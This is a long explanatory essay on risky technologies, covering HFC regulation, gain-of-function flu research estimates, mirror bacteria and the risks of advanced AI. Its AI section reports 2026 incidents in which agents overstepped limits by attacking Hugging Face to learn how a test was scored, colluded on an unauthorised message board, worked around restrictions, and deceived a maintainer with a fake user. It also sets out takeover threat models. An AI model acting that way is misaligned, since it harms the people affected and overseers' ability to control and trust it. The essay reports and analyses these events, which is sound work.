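Companies first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with HFCs, which do not damage it. HFCs are greenhouse gases, though the most common one warms the climate about an eighth as much, per kilogram, as the CFC it replaced. The substitution therefore helped the climate at first, but by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year as more people bought air conditioners.

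In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down by 80–85%, with deadlines between 2036 and 2047 depending on the country. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified it, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Without the amendment, annual HFC emissions were on course to nearly triple between 2020 and 2050. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 official ozone assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

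The same assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). A single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), and the large one followed a year later.

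Those dates may prove too early because of another exemption. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as feedstocks, or raw materials, for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators assumed only 0.5% would escape, but about 3.6% does. Feedstock use also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly to make the gases that replaced CFCs. At current rates, the leaks would delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven). Chemical companies never had to show that their feedstocks were not leaking, even though inhaler makers had to show repeatedly that they still needed CFCs.

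## Pandemic pathogen research and mirror bacteria: danger in the thing itself

Like CFCs, two products of modern biology are dangerous however carefully people make them. One is a virus that researchers have altered so that it might spread easily among people. The other is a mirror bacterium, a cell built from reversed versions of life's molecules, which nobody has yet made. Good laboratories can reduce the chance that either escapes, but an escaped organism multiplies, unlike a leaked gas.

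### Bird flu in ferrets

By 2014 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic, and which changes in wild viruses health agencies should watch for. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

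A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, H5N1 researchers voluntarily paused their work until January 2013 to allow time for debate (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The US government issued new rules the following month.

In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled live anthrax that they believed was dead. That October the government stopped new funding for any project reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily. Officials identified 18 projects that might qualify and exempted a few within months,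 according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The funding pause lasted until December 2017.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated how many deaths it might prevent. They multiplied together the probabilities of the steps from a laboratory accident to a pandemic, then multiplied the result by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

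They started with US laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. These had reported four infections of staff at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5–60% chance that an infected worker would start an epidemic nobody could control. The chance of causing a pandemic was therefore

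0.2% × (5% to 60%) = about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an altered bird flu would kill between 1% of those infected, if it had become much milder, and 60%, if it stayed as deadly as H5N1 seemed to be. The number of deaths would be

(24% to 38%) × 7 billion × (1% to 60%) = 17 million to 1.6 billion.

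They print this range as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million is probably a mistake, because their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year fits a low end of about 17 million. The expected number is high, even though the actual number would be zero in nearly every year, because a very rare accident could kill so many people.

A second set of records gave a higher risk. Laboratories at one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time years. At that rate, each full-time worker would cause an expected 10,000 to over 10 million deaths a year.

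Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

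### Once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied a month later that average laboratories were a poor guide to the one in Rotterdam. Staff there work through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, always work in pairs when handling animals, and are vaccinated against the virus they study. After any possible exposure, they take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Fouchier estimated how much each precaution reduced the risk.

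| Link in the chain | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Fouchier's figure is lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.014% | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and similar safeguards | No adjustment | Divide by 10 | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infection | No adjustment | Multiply by 0.35 | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | No adjustment | Multiply by 0.2 | 5 |
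| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | No adjustment | Divide by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divide by 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | No adjustment | Divide by 2 | 2 |
| Chance of an infection that spreads, per laboratory-year | Up to 0.12% | Less than 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million |

The starting rates differ partly because none of the reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier assumed less than one viral infection in the 70,000 person-years on record. Ten people have access to the Rotterdam laboratory. The two factors of 100 make the largest difference, a factor of 10,000 together, and Fouchier had no direct measurement of either in laboratory accidents.

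Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed almost every step. If nobody has seen an event in *n* trials, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3/*n*. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, close to the figure they had used. They called the factor of 10 for safeguards arbitrary. Many of the infected workers in the records already had vaccines or drugs, so subtracting the benefit again counts it twice. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccination make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100.

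Their most damaging objection is that quarantine and drugs work only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infected worker in ten goes unnoticed and spreads the virus as usual, even perfect precautions for the other nine would reduce the risk of spread only tenfold, not 10,000-fold. Investigators often cannot find the cause of a laboratory infection, which suggests that staff miss many exposures. In three accidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of the secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless, so precautions inside that laboratory could not have protected the people who received it.

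Fouchier's calculation could also contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. Then the overall risk is at least 1 in 10 million, over 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. Engineers had a similar problem with an official 1975 study of reactor accidents. *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's record of a symposium held during the pause, quotes the reviewers of that study. They could not tell whether its estimate was too high or too low, but were "certain that the error bands are understated".

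Fouchier was probably right that the Rotterdam laboratory was much safer than average. If its safeguards cut expected deaths tenfold, and drugs, vaccines and quarantine cut them another tenfold, Lipsitch and Inglesby's smallest estimate falls from about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year to 17. If there is also only a one-in-four chance that the altered virus is dangerous to people, the figure falls to about 4. That is still a great deal of risk for one laboratory to impose on the public.

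### Would the experiments save more lives?

Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This supports doing the experiments only if they reduce the natural risk. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people, and one of that size every 30 years would kill about 33,000 people a year on average. Experiments that cut this toll by 0.05% would save 17 lives a year, enough to offset the compromise estimate for one laboratory. The experiments would have to cut it by about 5% to offset Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure.

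CDC virologists said the experiments had already been useful. They had sent teams to Cambodia because H5N1 viruses there had genetic changes that the ferret studies had identified, and had used similar signs to assess another bird flu, H7N9. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether the experiments improved these decisions, since nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain in advance. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs.

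They also pointed out a tension in Fouchier's argument. If viruses adapted to ferrets are mostly harmless to people, the experiments are safer but poor predictors of human pandemics. If one altered strain in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health agencies relying on the results would watch for the wrong viruses three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued in his letter that biologists can learn from ferrets how flu travels through the air, just as they learn about immunity from mice, even if the results need careful checking before anyone applies them to people. That benefit is real but less urgent than advance warning of a pandemic, and safer experiments might provide some of it.

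Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore wanted funders to compare the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as vaccine research or surveillance. If other flu research would save as many lives, there is no reason to accept the extra risk.

### A thousand pages without a verdict

During the pause, NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to assess risks and benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarizes the resulting 1,001-page report, which appeared in December 2015. The analysts modelled how accidents happen, how often an infection gets out of local control and how a pandemic would then spread. They measured how much gain-of-function work added to the risk of studying natural viruses, rather than the total risk.

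They found that even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of laboratory accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. The most dangerous strain would spread like a pandemic flu and kill at least 5% of those infected, making it riskier than any known natural strain. They thought security deserved as much attention as safety, because one malicious infection of the public every 50–200 years would be as dangerous as all the accidents.

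Gryphon described the benefits only in words, so officials could not subtract the risks from them. It called some gain-of-function work critical, including experiments that help manufacturers grow flu vaccine and others that produce laboratory animals for testing coronavirus treatments. It found that the disputed experiments on how animal flu spreads help officials assess a new virus, especially when it has just emerged, but that other evidence contributes more. This distinction is useful because a ban on all gain-of-function research would also stop the critical work.

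The pause therefore only partly succeeded as a way to gain information. It produced a much better account of how accidents might happen, but the value of the riskiest experiments remained almost as uncertain as before.

### Charging for the risk

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed a way around this problem. Analysts can list the steps that lead to a laboratory pandemic and roughly estimate each one, but they cannot do the same for discoveries because nobody knows what those will be. When scientists rebuilt the 1918 flu virus in 2005, for example, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later argued that the work had helped manage the 2009 pandemic.

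Grant panels already weigh uncertain benefits against costs. Farquhar and his co-authors would therefore put a dollar value on the risk and add it to the project's cost. If an experiment costs $1 million and imposes $4 million of expected harm on the public, the panel should ask whether it is the best use of $5 million. A laboratory that found a safer method would pay less.

One way they suggest to set the price is for a government to require laboratories to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then estimate the risk, and would lose money if they guessed too low. The law would have to make laboratories pay for accidents even when nobody could prove negligence. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England, and farmers and the government bore the cost because nobody could show which party had been negligent.

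Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge a levy. A levy can cover deliberate misuse, which insurance handles badly. If terrorists used a published paper to make a weapon, a court might take years to decide whether the scientists who wrote it were liable. But researchers could press the public body to keep the levy low, and it would not lose money if it gave in.

No insurer could pay for a pandemic, so the law would have to cap what a laboratory owes, as the Price-Anderson Act does for US reactor owners. The cap would make the premium far lower than the expected harm. Suppose the cap is $10 billion and the chance of a pandemic is 0.01% a year. The fair premium is then $1 million a year. But if the pandemic would kill 17 million people and each death is valued at $10 million, the loss is $170 trillion and the expected harm is $17 billion a year. Farquhar and his co-authors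 accept that regulators must deal with the most extreme risks by means other than insurance.

A levy could charge the full amount, but people would still dispute the probabilities used to set it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies a charge of about $17 billion per laboratory-year, which would amount to a ban. Fouchier's implies less than $500,000, even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people. The compromise of 17 expected deaths gives $170 million, more than almost any experiment of this kind could justify. Whoever set the levy would have to choose a figure and defend it, though that would not settle who is right.

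A laboratory whose premium rises after every reported accident will report fewer accidents, so Farquhar and his co-authors would bar insurers from raising premiums over such reports. Work might also move to countries that charge nothing. Journals could discourage such moves by asking for proof of insurance before publishing certain papers.

### US policy from 2017 to 2026

The US government chose review over pricing. When the pause ended, a health department panel began reviewing individual projects that might create more dangerous pandemic pathogens, and it soon approved bird flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. COVID-19 revived the argument because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than it had first proposed, according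 to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025 and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. The order allowed 120 days for writing the new policy, but officials took more than 14 months. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours strict limits, complained that they had missed the deadline. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects were suspended and that about half concerned tuberculosis. That disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is hard to see how most of those projects could have started a pandemic.

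The new US Government policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously damage society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making an organism more harmful or transmissible, or reviving an extinct one. Projects that might come close to this definition can receive funding only after an independent body confirms that they do not meet it. Researchers who fail to recognize and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

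Whether an experiment falls under the ban depends partly on judgement, because a footnote requires officials to weigh the potential benefit for vaccines and treatments against the harm. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has wanted tighter controls for over a decade, but told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks.

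The critics have a good case about the wording. A scientist who risks five years without funding for misjudging a vague definition will probably avoid harmless projects too. The suspensions also continue until agencies have issued detailed guidance, due in mid-November 2026, and set up the review body. The policy mostly doesn't restrict privately funded research of this kind. Universities that take federal funds must report it, but the government says it would need new legislation to stop all of it.

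### What a mirror bacterium would be

The same policy prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Living things use only one form of most of their important molecules. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which behave normally in simple reactions but do not fit the molecules of ordinary life.

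The body's enzymes can hardly break down a mirror protein, so a drug made from one might last much longer than an ordinary drug. A mirror bacterium would be a complete living cell made from mirror-image molecules. Some biologists hoped to build one to learn about the origin of life and to produce mirror drugs.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota, first author of the article, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. The group also included immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists, whereas the organizers of Asilomar had consulted too few experts on infection. The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. They thought the first mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away.

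### Why better containment might not help

Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules. The *Science* group argued that people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, or respond too weakly to stop it. The viruses and many of the microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking it. A mirror bacterium could therefore be dangerous without any special ability to cause disease, because so little would stop it from growing. If it became established in soil or water, nobody could remove it.

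Engineers might try to make a mirror bacterium that could survive only in a laboratory, much as geneticists bred weakened bacteria for recombinant DNA work in the 1970s. The *Science* group did not think this was enough. The safeguard might fail, or somebody might remove it on purpose, and the first safe mirror cell would make it easier for others to build an unsafe one. The danger comes from the reversed molecules themselves, so a designer could not remove it and still have a mirror cell.

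They also thought that little would be lost by stopping. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without living cells, and the group wanted that research to continue. Patients could therefore still get mirror drugs, although mirror bacteria might have made large quantities more cheaply. As with CFCs, an alternative supplies most of the benefit. The main loss would be knowledge of whether mirror life is possible and how it would work.

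Suppose, generously, that mirror bacteria would bring $100 billion of benefits that nothing else could provide, and that a disaster would kill 1% of humanity, about 80 million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $800 trillion, so the break-even risk of disaster is about 1 in 8,000. Valuing lives this way probably understates such a large loss, which would make the acceptable risk even lower.

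The precautionary arguments that failed for Golden Rice are much stronger for mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria clearly meet three of Stephen Gardiner's four conditions for precaution, because nobody has reliable probabilities, the extra gains matter little and the feared outcome is unacceptable. The *Science* group also describes how the harm would happen, whereas Taleb and his co-authors did not identify a crop gene that would do enormous harm.

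### The dissent

The most disputed question is whether the danger is realistic. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, so the evidence comes from experiments with mirror molecules and from general knowledge of immunity and ecology. Sceptics doubt that a mirror cell could thrive outside a laboratory, because it could not digest most of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. The *Science* group replied that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and that a cell with few enemies might survive on a poor diet. Some of the immune system's several lines of defence might also work better against mirror bacteria than the group expects.

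These doubts lower the probability of a disaster, but they would have to lower it very far to justify building the cell. A sceptic who thinks the danger is 99% likely to be imaginary still accepts a 1% chance that it is real, some 80 times the break-even risk in the example above. Biologists can also learn more without building a mirror cell, for instance by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, so there is value in keeping the choice open until they have better evidence.

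A better objection is that a ban could also stop useful research. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who develops mirror-image molecular tools, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting that field over an organism that is still so far from being built. Some of the tools that would make mirror drugs cheaper would also make a mirror cell easier to build. A ban on only the finished cell would protect nearly all the useful chemistry, but might leave legal research a short step from disaster. A ban that applied much earlier would be safer but would block more of that chemistry.

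### From warning to policy

Scientists discussed mirror life at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 and at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June. Most of those involved agreed that nobody should create a mirror organism. A meeting in Manchester that September focused more on where research should stop. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, began a review in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life.

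The US funding ban of July 2026 goes further than a recommendation, but it mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote and does not specify how close a funded project may come to creating one. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had passed a law against creating mirror organisms and that scientists disagreed about the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making them as weapons, but not for peaceful research.

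A voluntary agreement may be enough for the next few years, because building a mirror cell would take a large team, a lot of money and several advances nobody has made yet. The agreement will become less reliable as the tools get cheaper. The best time to pass a binding law is probably now, while no company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria and very few scientists would have to give up their work.

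## Advanced AI: estimates of the harm of building it and the loss from forgoing it

Unlike mirror bacteria, AI already exists, and it has more than a billion users. The most capable systems are general-purpose models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on huge amounts of text and then on tasks with scored results. Many now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Critics fear that it would cause an existential catastrophe, that is, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

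### Four dangers

In a loss of control, an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and people can no longer stop it. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, warns that a system can produce answers people like without having the goals its developers intended (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent this training method and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks such a system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. He gives the example of a government that tries to shut down an AI while the public cannot tell which of the two is causing the trouble (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

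People can misuse AI without losing control of it. A criminal, terrorist or government could, for example, tell it to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon. AI could also make war more likely. Armies that compete to react fastest may leave decisions to autonomous weapons, so a mistake could escalate before anyone stepped in. A country might also attack a rival that seemed close to a decisive lead. Even if every system is obedient, AI could concentrate power dangerously, because rulers now depend on workers and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could replace many of them.

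*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 272 experts about each such danger separately. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and read each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy.

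| Danger | If current practice continues | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unequal benefits | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals (misalignment) | About 17% | 9% |
| Races between companies or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would be misleading, and war has no separate row. The percentages are high partly because the threshold is low enough that one extremely expensive cyberattack would count, as would Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage. Even with precautions, none of the 24 risks in the study fell below 5%, which suggests that some experts were reluctant to give very small numbers. The ranking is more informative, and it puts misuse and concentration of power at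 least as high as loss of control over the next few years.

### Estimates of the worst outcomes

In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

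The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events). In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

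Many AI safety researchers give much higher estimates. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports Hinton's, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest, from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

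| Who | Outcome | Period and conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No time limit | 5% |
| LEAP experts (median) | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts (median) | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
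| Geoffrey Hinton | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | No period given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | A full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months | 75% |

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

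In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", but he gave no percentage. He saw meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months. His warning deserves some weight because, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes, he had long expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe.

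The 75% estimate comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate covers only the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and it assumes that companies move through this period as fast as they can. The group gave the number "for the sake of example" and called it highly uncertain. It also guessed that strict safety rules could reduce the risk to about 40%. If both courses were equally likely, the overall risk would be about 58%, so quoting 75% as the group's unconditional forecast is a mistake.

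### Where the numbers come from

These probabilities are judgements, not calculations from records of past disasters. A survey respondent may think for a minute, while a LEAP panellist writes out reasons. Hinton calls his own numbers "just gut feelings".

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why AI is harder to assess than a drug. Doctors testing a drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. Insurers describe total losses over a period as

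*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of disasters and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. With AI, analysts don't know the likely *n*, and they can't estimate *Z* for a disaster that nobody has imagined. If they count only disasters that have already happened, they will underestimate the risk.

Carpenter and his co-authors therefore want one team to write detailed accounts of possible disasters and another, made up of insurance underwriters, to estimate how likely and how expensive each would be. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Keeping the teams separate is sensible because vivid stories tend to seem more likely than they are. The estimates would still be guesses, though the method might make them more careful.

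Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in the harm being estimated. The median LEAP expert sees a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, but only a 5% chance, even with rapid progress, that it will kill over 10% of humanity by then. The estimates also cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates would both imply about 1% a year, and Williams's about 33%.

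Experts still disagree after differences in the questions are taken into account. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, three times the researchers' mean. People who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety, which raises that group's estimates, while people who make their living from AI may prefer not to believe it is dangerous.

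Estimates from AI models can't settle the matter. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement probably reflects the human writing they were trained on, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

The lowest estimates now look less reliable, because many forecasters underestimated AI. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The panel's estimates for rapid progress are therefore more relevant than those for slow progress, though its error about speed does not show that it misjudged the danger.

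### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

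Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, though Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Christiano told his Toronto audience about another case, from a British safety test, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and then created a fake user to help persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable.

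In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested what two OpenAI models could do rather than how they behave. The models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

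For AI to cause an existential catastrophe, harmful behaviour would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and they would have to be unable to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that evidence for one step does not establish the others. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence for the first step. Agents ignored restrictions, deceived people and cooperated with each other, and the British test shows that some models have the skill to do serious damage. There is much less evidence for the later steps. People found out what the agents had done, though stronger systems might hide such behaviour better. The damage was limited, and the Hugging Face attackers seem to have been seeking information about a test rather than power.

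How much these incidents should raise a person's estimate of the risk depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone put the risk of catastrophe at 5% before the incidents, and thinks such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The odds rise from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of about 14%. Someone who thinks the incidents were equally likely in both worlds has no reason to change their estimate.

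### What AI has already delivered

Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. AI had made ideas easier to produce, and the bottleneck had moved to testing them.

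In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof at once, progress was much faster. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026) reports that five outside experts accepted the proof. Dozens of Claude agents directed by one researcher had already written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

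These results are stronger evidence of AI's abilities than of its benefits to society. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) uses a proof from an Anthropic model to overturn two long-standing beliefs about how fast computers can solve certain problems. For one problem, the number of steps for *n* numbers falls from about *n*² to *n*^1.9992. With a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, even ignoring the new method's overhead. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, argues that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

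### Forecasts for medicine and growth

LEAP's panellists also forecast AI's benefits in a survey from June to July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers.

| Measure | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
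| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 5% becomes 2.7 times as large, compared with 1.5 times at 2%. The experts expected developing economies to gain less from rapid progress, with growth rising from 4.4% in 2025 to close to 6% in 2050, partly because robots might bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat whatever happens with AI.

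Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an earlier survey in which experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs by 2040. Such a share may mean that AI finds better drugs, or only that drug companies use it for work they would have done anyway.

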